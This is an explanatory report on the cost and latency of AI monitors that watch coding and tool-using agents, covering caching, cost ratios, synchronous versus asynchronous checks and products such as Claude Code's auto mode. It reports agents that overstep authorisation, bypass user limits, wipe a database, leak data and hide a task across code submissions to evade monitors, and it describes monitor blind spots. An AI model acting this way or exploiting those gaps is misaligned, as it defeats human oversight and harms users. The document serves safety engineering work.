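# Compute and latency budgets for real-time monitoring of many interacting AI agents

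## AI agents, monitors and the two budgets

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a code runner, a web browser or a payment service. It can edit a file or send an email itself, whereas a chatbot gives its user text and leaves the rest to them. Developers often run many agents at once in a group called a fleet, whose members may exchange messages or share files. Agents act faster than people can follow, so developers have begun to watch them with other AI systems, called monitors. A monitor reads what an agent does, and sometimes its reasoning or internal activity, and flags or blocks unwanted behaviour.

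A monitor that is itself a large AI model needs the same kind of hardware as the agent, and an agent that has to wait for the monitor's result works more slowly. How much checking a developer can do, and how quickly each check has to finish, depends first on how the agent gets from one step to the next.

### One agent, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project to other programmers. The software around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and produces a chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. It then outputs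 a tool call, in this case a shell command to print the current README.

The harness runs that command, since the model cannot, then adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The model may next generate a tool call to edit the file, then another to inspect the result, and so on until it writes a message to the user instead. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The transcript is the full record of instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results. When the conversation grows too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a condensed version, so monitoring the whole transcript requires keeping a separate copy.

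Because every action passes through the harness, a monitor has two natural places to step in, before a tool call runs and before the model reads the result. The coding agent described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* has a check at both. Before a command runs, a monitor model compares it with what the user asked for and can refuse it. After a web page or file comes back, a separate check looks for planted instructions that might hijack the agent and adds a warning if it finds any. If the monitor refuses a command, the agent receives the reason and may try another approach. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness stops the agent and turns to the human user.

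A synchronous monitor makes the agent wait for its result before continuing. An asynchronous monitor checks the agent's activity as it happens or afterwards, so it can only raise an alarm or stop later actions.

Developers disagree about what the monitor should read. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues for including the agent's reasoning, because this can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. Anthropic's monitor receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, because the agent's explanations could persuade the monitor to make a bad decision. On Anthropic's own test set of overreaching actions, the monitor did worse when it also had the agent's messages and the tool results. A developer can run both kinds of monitor, and each will catch some cases that the other misses. However, OpenAI does not show outside customers its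 models' raw reasoning, so a company that rents one of these models can read its actions in full but only a summary of its chain of thought.

### What a check costs

AI companies measure text in tokens, which are short chunks, often a word or part of one. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, an average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a research paper about 125,000. Tool results, such as fetched pages and papers, can therefore be much longer than the rest of a transcript, and a monitor that skips them, as Anthropic's does, has much less text to process.

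Reading a token costs less than writing one. The hardware can process many tokens of a prompt at once, but it has to run the model again for every token it writes, because each depends on the one before. Anthropic charges $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written for Claude Opus 5.5, and the same one-to-five ratio holds for its other models. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship, and $0.20 and $1.20 for the much smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Prices are only a rough stand-in for computing power, because they include a profit margin and OpenAI labels one of its current prices promotional. But they are public, and they are what most developers pay.

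This asymmetry favours monitors, which mostly read. But an agent's prompt grows with every step, and a monitor that checks each action in context rereads the whole history each time. Suppose a run has 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens. The final transcript is 100,000 tokens long, but a model that rereads it from the beginning at every step processes just over five million. At the price of Opus 5.5, the reading alone would cost $20.20.

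Caching removes most of that cost. The provider stores the results of its computation on the earlier text and reuses them when the same text appears again. Anthropic charges between 2.5% and 10% of the normal reading price for cached text, depending on the model. It also adds a 25% surcharge when it first stores the text for five minutes. The rate for cached text with Opus 5.5 is 5%, so caching cuts the cost of the run above from $20.20 to about $1.49.

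Bolin explains that a cache can be reused only if the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the old one, and that changing the model prevents reuse. A monitor that runs on a different model, or opens with its own instructions, therefore cannot use the agent's cache and has to build its own. It can do so with little computation if the unchanging text comes first and the question about the latest action comes last. In Anthropic's system, the second, more careful check receives the same text as the first with only the final instruction changed, so nearly all of its input comes from the cache. Caches also expire, so if an agent runs a ten-minute test suite, a five-minute cache will be gone before the monitor needs it again.

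Reasoning is the other large cost. Many current models, including those that serve as monitors, can write a chain of thought before they give a verdict. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that customers pay for these tokens even though they never see them. According to a reply on OpenAI's developer forum, under the question *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, 3,000 tokens of reasoning followed by a 300-token answer cost the same as about 3,300 tokens of answer. Reasoning makes up an even larger share of a monitor's output, since its answer may be a single word. At the price of Opus 5.5, reading 2,000 fresh tokens costs 0.8 cents and writing a one-token verdict costs almost nothing, while 1,000 tokens of reasoning before the verdict add 2 cents. This is why the first check in Anthropic's system answers yes or no without reasoning, and the system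 uses reasoning only on actions that the first check has flagged.

### Two budgets

A developer who monitors agents has two budgets. The compute budget limits how much the developer can spend on checking, and the latency budget limits how long a check can take. The monitor's reasoning uses both, because the tokens cost money and the model writes them one after another while the agent waits. A monitor can still stay within one budget and exceed the other.

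AI companies sell the same model at different speeds and prices. Anthropic offers a batch service at half price for work that is not urgent and, for some models, a fast mode at double price that writes up to 2.5 times as quickly. As an example, suppose a monitor on Opus 5.5 reads 2,000 fresh tokens per action and writes 200 tokens of reasoning and verdict, at 50 tokens per second at normal speed. It has a compute budget of 1.5 cents and a latency budget of two seconds per action. The example ignores reading time, and its budgets and writing speed are invented, but the prices are real.

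| How the monitor runs | Cost per check | Time to verdict | Within 1.5 cents? | Within 2 seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch service | 0.6 cents | Long after the action | Yes | No |
| Standard service | 1.2 cents | 4 seconds | Yes | No |
| Fast mode | 2.4 cents | 1.6 seconds | No | Yes |

Every row uses the same model, text and reasoning, so the monitor should be equally good at spotting trouble in each. The rows differ only in how they trade money against time. The developer could meet both budgets by dropping the reasoning, which brings the standard check down to 0.8 cents and makes the writing time negligible. Using a smaller model would also meet both budgets. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, costs a fortieth as much for the same tokens. Either change may make the monitor worse at spotting trouble, and the choice of monitor largely depends on how much worse, which has to be measured.

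A two-second delay on each of 300 tool calls adds ten minutes to a run. Developers therefore look for actions that need no check and for chances to run checks while the agent is working. Anthropic lets its coding agent edit files inside the user's project without consulting the monitor, since the user can review and undo those edits. OpenAI's servers run safety checks in parallel with the model's own work, according to ByteByteGo's *How ChatGPT Optimizes its Agent Loop*, which draws on interviews with the company's engineers. A check that finishes while the model is still writing uses compute but adds no delay.

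Adding agents strains the compute budget more than the latency budget. A thousand agents need roughly a thousand times as much checking as one, but no agent waits longer if there is enough hardware to run the checks in parallel. This estimate holds only if a monitor can judge each agent alone, so it fails when agents work together, as OpenAI's did when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

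### Why the question has become pressing

An agent that can only look things up may mislead its user, but one that can act on outside software could also delete a database. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, covers 177,436 publicly available tools built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most widely used open standard for connecting agents to outside software. The study used an AI model to sort the tools into those for perceiving, reasoning and acting. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Among tools from registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%. Much of the growth came from tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. These are hard to control with simple rules because the same tool can fetch a needed file or malware.

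The 65% is a share of downloads, not of what agents do. A download doesn't show that an agent ever called the tools in a package, yet Stein counts each download as one use of every tool in it. Download figures exist for only 3,854 of the 19,388 packages. Action tools make up 36% of published tools. The starting share is also slightly uncertain, since the paper has 27% but a chart caption in the UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same research, has 24%. None of this reverses the trend, which is large. For the budgets, the growth in volume probably matters more than the change in share, because downloads of these packages rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026.

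People cannot do this checking by hand, at least not in the way coding tools have asked them to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of its agent's permission requests. The company also paid 1,053 testers to work through a coding session in which one request had been replaced with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, while the automated monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. The gap between testers and monitor may be smaller in real use, because Anthropic sells the monitor and people in a test environment have less to lose than people working on their own code. These caveats are less likely to explain the decline over a session, which would presumably be steeper for someone supervising many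 agents.

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026, *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*) argue that regulators and developers now count on real-time monitoring that hardly anyone has built at the necessary scale. They point to the compute that monitors use, and to the costs of storing logs and paying experts to investigate what the monitors flag, which neither the compute budget nor the latency budget covers. Monitors also need to be fast. The paper reports that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it, so a monitor that read the day's transcripts overnight would have been too late, however little compute it used.

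## The cost ratio between a monitor and the agent it watches

The cost ratio is the monitor's compute divided by the compute of the agent activity it covers. At a ratio of 20%, the monitor uses 20 units of compute for every 100 the agent uses. Developers can use the ratio to compare monitors across runs of different lengths, but it is hard to interpret without knowing which agent compute is in the denominator.

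### What to divide by

The percentage of compute that monitoring adds depends on what it is measured against. Suppose a company monitors 30% of its inference (running trained models, as opposed to training them), and its monitors use 20% as much compute as the agents they watch. Monitoring then adds 6% to the company's total inference. If training takes up half of the company's hardware, monitoring adds only 3% to its total compute.

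An engineer choosing between two monitors needs the 20%, which is also what monitoring would add if the company extended it to all its inference. Someone ordering hardware to run the models needs the 6%. The 3% is the least informative, because it could come from a monitor that uses little compute or from one that uses a lot but covers very little of the inference. OpenAI's estimate of about 20% is a share of "the inference compute being monitored", and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not disclose how much of its compute that is.

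The ratio also depends on which part of the agent's run is measured. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) compares its monitor with an agent step of exactly 256 written tokens, so that the comparison is the same for every model. The monitor rereads the growing transcript at each check while the agent step stays fixed, so the ratio rises during the run. Measuring only the first ten steps would therefore give a much lower ratio than measuring the whole run.

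A monitor can also use more compute than the agent it watches. *The Agent Knew* (2026) measured a reasoning monitor that used four to eight times as much compute as the agent's own turn, even in its best case.

### The cost formula

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give a formula for the cost of monitoring one transcript. In words, it is:

cost = (price per token read × tokens read) + (price per token written × samples per verdict × tokens written per sample)

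Both token counts are totals over all the checks in a run.

The number of tokens a monitor reads depends on how often it checks and how much of the transcript it sees each time. A monitor that sees only the latest message reads each message at most once, while one that sees the whole transcript so far rereads the earlier messages at every check.

The tokens written are the monitor's explanation and its score. A developer can ask the same question several times and average the scores, which makes the result less erratic but multiplies the tokens written. The formula multiplies only these tokens because a model can read a prompt once and then write five answers to it. The benchmark uses five samples for most of the models run on the researchers' own hardware and one for the two rented models. These returned one answer per request, so five samples would have meant sending the prompt five times.

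Expensive models cost roughly ten times as much per token as cheap ones, according to Pramod and colleagues, but the gap can be wider. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 at forty times the price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

The formula has a single price for reading, so it leaves out caching. Park and colleagues, who study the cost of agents rather than monitors, use separate prices for text the provider has already cached, text it is caching for the first time, other new text, and output. For a monitor that rereads a long transcript, the price of cached text matters most.

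### How rereading grows

In the earlier example of a run with 100 steps that each add 1,000 tokens, a monitor that reads each step once reads 100,000 tokens, and one that rereads the whole transcript at every step reads 5.05 million. A monitor that rereads the whole transcript only at every tenth step reads 550,000 tokens (10,000 the first time, 20,000 the second, and so on up to 100,000).

A model that rereads a run from the beginning at every step reads *m* × *T* × (*T* + 1) / 2 tokens in total, where *T* is the number of steps and *m* is the number of tokens per step. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) uses the same expression to estimate how much its own agents read over an average of about 55 turns. The total grows with the square of the number of steps, so a run twice as long needs about four times as much reading. Checking only every tenth step cuts the total by a factor of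 about nine here, but it still grows quadratically for long enough runs.

Caching makes the rereading cheaper. Suppose cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, as *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) assumes in its estimates of what agents cost. At every step, the monitor pays full price for 1,000 new tokens and a tenth of the price for the rest. Over the 100-step run, that is 100,000 tokens at full price and 4.95 million at a tenth, which costs the same as 595,000 new tokens, excluding any surcharge for storing the text. The cost still grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A 200-step run would cost the equivalent of 2.19 million new tokens, about 3.7 times as much.

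With caching, a monitor that rereads everything at every tenth step costs as much as processing 145,000 new tokens, provided the cache lasts through the ten steps between checks. If the cache expires before each check, the monitor costs the full price of all 550,000 tokens, almost as much as checking at every step with a working cache. Checking less often may therefore save very little when the agent is slow.

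Real monitors may save less from caching than this example assumes. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that checks agent transcripts against the rules in the agent's instructions, using about nine model calls per transcript. Only 37% of its input came from a cache. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, this saves about a third of the input cost. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) found that a coding agent running on Claude Opus got 99.3% of its input from a cache, which cut its total bill by 88.6%. An agent adds text only to the end of its prompt, whereas a monitor whose nine calls contain different questions has to put the transcript before the question in each call to benefit as much.

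### The agent's own bill

The agent also rereads its context, so its cost, the denominator of the ratio, is larger than it first appears. Park and colleagues analysed about 18,000 recorded runs of Claude Code and Codex by real users. Runs averaged 99,000 tokens and 84 steps in one collection and 140,000 tokens and 87 steps in the other, so the 100-step example is close to ordinary use. Rereading cached context was the largest cost in these runs and made up as much as 73% of the bill in the longest ones. The standard coding benchmarks produced much shorter runs, averaging 19,000 to 62,000 tokens depending on the benchmark and the model. A monitor that rereads whole transcripts will therefore look cheaper on those benchmarks than it is in real use.

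Suppose the agent in the example writes 200 of the 1,000 tokens in each step, and writing a token costs five times as much as reading a new one. Its reading then costs as much as reading 595,000 new tokens, and its writing adds the equivalent of 100,000 more, for a total of 695,000. The table divides the cost of several possible monitors by that total. All the figures are illustrative, and "one word" means the monitor writes a single token as its verdict.

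| Monitor's model | What it reads | What it writes | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the agent | Each step once | One word | 14% |
| Same as the agent | Everything, every tenth step, cached | One word | 21% |
| Same as the agent | Everything, every step, cached | One word | 86% |
| Same as the agent | Everything, every step, cached | Five samples of 200 tokens | 158% |
| Same as the agent | Everything, every step, no cache | One word | 727% |
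| A fortieth of the price | Everything, every step, cached | One word | 2% |

A monitor of the same size as the agent that rereads everything at every step has the same input cost as the agent and close to the same total cost, even if it writes almost nothing. In practice the ratio would be somewhat lower than the 86% in the table, because the agent also has to reread its standing instructions and tool descriptions at every step, and a monitor can mostly do without them. Park and colleagues count 12,800 tokens of these in Claude Code. Including them would raise the agent's cost by about 140,000 and lower the ratio to 71%.

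Changes that make agents use less compute can raise or lower the ratio. If an agent reads five files in one step instead of five steps, both it and the monitor reread the transcript fewer times. Other savings help only the agent. Park and colleagues found that agents later use 27% of the tokens in their tool results, and proposed removing the unused parts so that they don't stay in the agent's context for the rest of the run. A monitor cannot safely drop the same text, because an instruction planted in a web page may be in a part that was irrelevant to the task. If the agent's context shrinks and the monitor's doesn't, the ratio rises even though the monitor uses no more compute than before.

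### What more reading and writing buy

Whether the 86% monitor is worth using instead of the 14% one depends on how much more it catches. Pramod and colleagues tested this on about 6,200 transcripts covering two kinds of misuse. In one, a user splits a harmful request into pieces that each look innocent. In the other, someone plants an instruction in a tool result, such as an email, and the agent follows it. They compared monitors that saw only the agent's latest message with monitors that saw the whole conversation so far. Both judged the agent's latest action.

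The table gives the share of harmful transcripts that each monitor caught while flagging at most 10% of harmless ones. The monitors are four sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of openly available models from Alibaba. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.

| Monitor size | Split requests, latest message only | Split requests, whole conversation | Planted instructions, latest message only | Planted instructions, whole conversation |
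|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 69% | 78% | 59% | 46% |
| 4 billion | 73% | 90% | 60% | 73% |
| 9 billion | 70% | 93% | 62% | 88% |
| 27 billion | 84% | 95% | 75% | 99.8% |

For the largest model, rereading cut the share of missed split requests from 16% to 5% and nearly eliminated missed planted instructions. The smallest model got worse at spotting planted instructions when given more context, perhaps because it could not keep track of a long conversation. A developer using a very small monitor to save money should check that the extra context helps.

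In the table, a larger monitor and a smaller one that reads more perform roughly equally well for similar compute, at least on these transcripts. Compute per token is approximately proportional to size among models of the same design, so on the 100-step run, the 4-billion-parameter model with the whole conversation and a working cache would use slightly less compute than the 27-billion-parameter model with only the latest messages. The smaller model caught more of the split requests (90% against 84%) and about as many of the planted instructions (73% against 75%).

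How the developer phrases the question can matter more than either. Another monitor in the benchmark also reads the whole conversation, but it judges the intent of all the tasks together rather than the agent's latest action. It also runs more often, checking after every message instead of only the agent's own. With Google's Gemma 4 as the monitor, it did about as well as guessing on planted instructions, with an AUC of 0.52. AUC is the chance that a monitor gives a harmful transcript a higher score than a harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. The harmless transcripts in that test also contain planted instructions, which the agent ignores, so a monitor that reacts to the instruction itself cannot tell them from the harmful ones. Asking about the agent's action instead raised the AUC to 0.985 and cost less.

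Longer monitor output added cost but improved AUC little or not at all. Four of the benchmark's prompts have one version that asks for a score immediately and another that asks for step-by-step reasoning first. With Gemma 4, reasoning multiplied output tokens by between 49 and 80 and raised AUC on split requests by 0.013 to 0.036. With Qwen3.6, a slightly newer model than those in the table, it multiplied output tokens by between 38 and 113, and AUC fell a little for all four prompts. Total cost rises by much less than these multiples because the versions without reasoning produce so little output. In the largest increase, with Qwen3.6, output went from 156 tokens per transcript to 17,577. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, that output costs as much as reading about 88,000 tokens.

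This is fairly weak evidence against reasoning in general. All four prompts include the user's messages and the tool results but leave out what the agent wrote, so the monitor may not have had much to reason about. By contrast, *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, found that a weak monitor watching a strong agent did better when it could use more computation on each case. A developer would have to test reasoning on the particular monitor and threat before deciding to use it.

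The detection rates are probably too high. Gemma 4 wrote the agent's side of every transcript and invented the results of the tool calls, and Pramod and colleagues warn that good performance on their benchmark doesn't show how well a monitor would catch an adversary deliberately trying to evade it. A false alarm rate of 10% of harmless runs would also be far too high for a company with thousands of agents, and most of the main Gemma monitors had no setting that could limit false alarms to 2%. The comparisons between monitors are more dependable than the rates, since the main pattern held across most of the models the researchers tried.

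The benchmark also marks the stretch in each harmful transcript between the agent's first commitment to harm and the action that completes it, which helps in deciding how often to check. With planted instructions, this stretch is typically two messages long, because the agent announces what it will do and then does it. Both messages belong to the same step, so a monitor that runs at every tenth step has about a one in ten chance of checking in time. With split requests, the stretch is typically ten messages, or three to four steps, which raises the chance to roughly one in three. Spacing out the checks saves most of the reading, but the monitor will usually find the harm after it has happened.

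### Runs that last for days

Reading each step only once saves compute, but it can miss harm that shows only across several steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model that can work on a problem by itself for very long periods. The model kept going where earlier ones had given up, and it took unwanted actions that OpenAI's evaluations had not revealed. In some cases, each step looked acceptable but nobody would have approved the result. OpenAI concluded that checking individual actions was no longer enough to follow where a run was heading, and it paused access to the model.

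Before restoring access, OpenAI added a monitor that checks the whole run, as it develops, for signs that the model is bypassing a limit set by the user or the safety system. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity.

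The post has no detection rates, and the model does not necessarily repeat the same misbehaviour in a replay. OpenAI had also retrained the model to take fewer unwanted actions and remember its instructions for longer, so the absence of serious incidents in the first weeks after access resumed may be due as much to the training as to the monitor. The monitor's first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. OpenAI did not publish what the monitor costs. The main evidence for reading whole runs is the incidents themselves, which a monitor that read one step at a time could easily have missed.

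Long runs also have the highest rereading costs. At 1,000 tokens per step, a run of 1,000 steps fills the largest context that current models accept, about a million tokens according to Park and colleagues. Rereading all of it at every step would cost a monitor the equivalent of 51 million new tokens, even with caching. The agent's reading costs much less because its harness condenses long conversations into summaries. If that happens every 100 steps, and the summaries are short enough to ignore, the agent's reading costs the equivalent of about six million new tokens. For a monitor of the same size, rereading the full record would then cost more than eight times as much as the agent's reading.

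The monitor could read the agent's summaries instead, but then it would depend on the agent's own account of what it had done. It could also keep its own notes. If it read each new step together with 5,000 tokens of notes, it would read six million tokens over the run, about as many as the agent is billed for, and the total would grow in proportion to the length of the run rather than its square. There is some evidence that keeping notes also works better. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland (2026) in which an agent spread a hidden task over several code submissions. Monitors that only saw more of the history missed it, while one that tracked how suspicion was building up caught it. However, the monitor has to decide what to write down before it knows what will matter, so its notes may lack a detail that seemed harmless at step 50 but becomes important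 at step 900.

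## Checking before an action runs and checking afterwards

A monitor that detects a harmful action only after it has run can still be useful, because some damage takes hours to occur and some is easy to reverse. An agent has to wait for a synchronous monitor but not for an asynchronous one, so developers have good reason to check afterwards where that gives enough protection, and to make agents wait only where it doesn't.

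### When a late alarm is early enough

Detection time is the interval between an action and the alarm about it. Response time is the interval between the alarm and the moment when a person or an automatic control stops the agent or reverses what it did. Time to harm is the interval between the action and the first damage that nobody can cheaply undo. Asynchronous monitoring is enough if

detection time + response time < time to harm

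or if the developer can repair the damage at an acceptable cost. The second condition covers damage that is expensive to repair but rare. If restoring a database takes an engineer half a day and happens once a year, that may cost less than delaying every agent all year.

The time it takes to respond to an alarm is easy to forget. An alarm that arrives within ten seconds gives little protection if the only person who can act on it is asleep. Pausing the agent automatically is faster, but then every false alarm interrupts its work.

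A faulty code change usually does no harm until it runs for real customers, perhaps a day later. Until then, an engineer can reverse it with one command, so an asynchronous monitor has hours to catch it. The exception is a change that triggers an automatic process. Anthropic's coding monitor blocks a commit that would make a build script send secrets to a new destination, because the build may start as soon as the agent uploads the change.

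Deleting a database takes seconds, so any alarm will come too late, and recovery depends on having a recent backup. With hourly backups, a company loses up to an hour of data, plus the time restoration takes. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from July 2025 in which an AI coding assistant wiped a startup's live database during a routine migration. The assistant's actions had looked harmless until then, so even a fast monitor would have had little to warn about beforehand.

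The time to harm varies more for payments. If the bank sends transfers in a batch at the end of the day, a monitor has hours to flag a bad one. An instant transfer is final within seconds, and getting the money back depends on the recipient. The developer can lengthen the time to harm by scheduling all of an agent's payments an hour ahead, which gives an asynchronous monitor an hour to catch a bad one without making the agent wait.

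Leaked data is the hardest case because the harm is done in the time one network request takes. A company can replace a leaked password, which limits the harm to whatever someone did with it first, but it can't take back leaked customer records. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested YoloFS, which shows an agent a summary of its file changes after each command and lets it undo them. They used 682 coding tasks in which the obvious way to carry out the request causes harm. With YoloFS, 21.2% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% when nothing checked the agent. Wu and colleagues attribute this to credentials that the agent had already sent. The difference is small enough to be chance, and the two agents ran in different software, but there is no sign that undoing helped.

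### What waiting costs

Synchronous checking lengthens a run by a fraction equal to the share of actions checked times the duration of a check, divided by the agent's usual time per action. The table applies this formula to an example agent that acts every six seconds.

| Check | Average wait per action | Effect on the run |
|---|---|---|
| Half a second on every action | 0.5 seconds | 8% longer |
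| 30 seconds on every action | 30 seconds | Six times as long |
| 30 seconds on 2% of actions | 0.6 seconds | 10% longer |
| Half a second on every action, then 30 seconds on 2% | 1.1 seconds | 18% longer |

Checking 2% of actions slowly and carefully takes about as much time as checking all of them quickly. However, something has to select that 2%, and the selection has to include the harmful actions. The last row covers the case where a quick monitor selects the actions and the agent waits for that too.

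The same check causes a larger relative delay for a faster agent. A half-second check adds 8% to a six-second step but 50% to a one-second step. As models get faster, a monitor must also get faster to keep the relative delay the same.

A half-second check is realistic for a small monitor. Felicia and colleagues tested one built on GPT-4.1 mini, an older and inexpensive OpenAI model, and measured 0.51 to 0.85 seconds per check, depending on how much of the run it read. Checks of that length would make the example run 9% to 14% longer. In another of their tests, asking the monitor to reason before its verdict raised the time per check from 0.32 to 0.89 seconds and barely improved the results. The timings are approximate, since the same default set-up took 0.71 seconds in the first test and 0.32 in the second.

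### Waiting less

A developer can start a check before the agent needs its result. If the agent runs a four-second test suite during a five-second check, it waits only one second. But the test suite has already run by the time the check finishes, so the check protects only the next action. This is reasonable for commands that cannot do lasting damage themselves, but it is useless for a deletion or an upload. For those, the developer can save time only by starting the check sooner or shortening the route to the monitor. Anthropic has shortened the route for many of its checks by running them on the server as part of requests that a session already sends to the model, instead of sending separate requests from the user's computer.

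Another way is to hold only the actions that could do harm outside a safe area. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex does this. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to files and the network, where most of its actions run without approval. When it asks to do something beyond the sandbox, a second agent approves or refuses the request. OpenAI reports that this reviewer approves around 99% of requests, and that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than when people approve the actions themselves.

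The agent rarely has to wait, but which actions are reviewed depends on where the sandbox boundary is. OpenAI's documentation for the feature, *Auto-review*, warns that the reviewer evaluates only requests to cross that boundary. An agent can therefore overwrite the user's source code inside the sandbox without review. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because most of the harms in their tests would not have reached its reviewer.

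Some users make a similar distinction. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviewed engineers at three companies that use Anthropic's coding monitor. One of them goes back to approving each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. Another has set the monitor never to approve messages to other people. Anthropic published the interviews to promote the product, but in both cases satisfied customers don't rely on it for actions that are hard to undo.

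A third approach is to run the action first and reverse it if a monitor rejects it. Wu and colleagues built Caper, which does this for shell commands. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command in a container with no network access, and records which files the command changes, what it prints and where it tries to connect. A monitor model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the monitor approves, Caper keeps the changes and the agent receives the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

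The main benefit is that the monitor has more information when it judges an action. The text of a command often doesn't show what it will do. For example, the same project cleanup command may delete temporary files in one folder and source code in another, depending on a file of build instructions. Wu and colleagues made 102 tasks in which a tool the user asks for also destroys a file, and paired each with a harmless version that has the same request and command. The table shows how the same monitor model performed when given different information.

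| What the monitor sees | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting a command's effects prevented as much harm as observing them, but when predicting, the monitor also had to refuse most harmless tasks. It could reliably distinguish these from harmful ones only by observing the command as it ran.

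Caper still makes the agent wait, because it withholds each command's output until the monitor decides. The monitor took a median of 3.2 seconds to decide, about the same as without the report, and the snapshot added roughly half a second to each approved command. Together, these delays would make a run about 60% longer for an agent that runs a shell command every six seconds. Letting the agent continue while the monitor decides would avoid the delay, but a refusal would then discard every step the agent had taken since that command.

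Rollback also works only for effects that stay inside the container. Caper blocks outgoing connections and reports the attempt, so a stolen password can't leave while the monitor is deciding, but a task that needs to send an email can't be tried out this way. The tests also don't include an attacker who adapts to the system. A malicious program could detect the sandbox and act harmlessly until later, or split a harmful change across several commands that each look harmless.

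### A synchronous monitor: Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode, the monitor in Anthropic's coding agent, uses a rule to decide which actions must wait for a check before they run. It launched on 24 March 2026 with the mid-sized model Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the monitor (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). According to Anthropic, auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and one popular code editor, and the monitor is usually the newer Sonnet 5.

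The software first sorts the agent's actions by whether they need a check before running. Reading and searching files changes nothing, so these actions mostly run immediately. Edits inside the project, which the user can undo, also run without a check. The agent has to wait for a check before it runs most shell commands, fetches a web page, calls an outside service, changes files elsewhere on the computer or starts another agent.

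Users can write rules that approve certain commands in advance, and commands that match a rule skip the monitor. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, such as one that approves every Python program, because a Python program can do almost anything. Without this suspension, many users would have unintentionally disabled most of the protection. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving shell commands, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow arbitrary code.

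The monitor's instructions tell it to judge an action by what it would do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the monitor has to judge the script as well as the command that starts it. It also has to assume that the user has not authorised anything the agent chose by itself. For example, a request to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code) does not authorise deleting a batch of them from a shared server. More than twenty default rules cover actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the company, weakening security settings and skipping a required review.

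The monitor still doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the tool results, but Anthropic has given it a few more facts since the launch. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, the software checks whether any exists and passes the answer to the monitor. It also checks whether a code repository is public before the agent uploads anything to it. Both facts affect whether the user could undo the damage, which may not be clear from the command's text.

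The monitor's first stage is a quick yes-or-no check with instructions to block when in doubt. The second stage uses reasoning and can overturn a block. Anthropic tested the two stages on three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases of an agent being overeager (trying to help but going beyond what the user had authorised), and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out of the company.

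| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but roughly triples the number of missed dangerous actions. It reviews only actions that the first stage blocked, so it can wrongly allow a dangerous action but can't catch one that the first stage missed.

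With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that makes 100 checked calls has about a one in three chance of at least one wrongful block, if errors are independent. This is tolerable because the agent usually needs only one extra attempt after a false alarm. The software company Gusto told Vorwerck that about 10% of its sessions since the middle of May 2026 had included a refusal, whether correct or mistaken.

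The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%. It corresponds to about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set excludes actions that nobody noticed, which may well be harder for a monitor to detect too.

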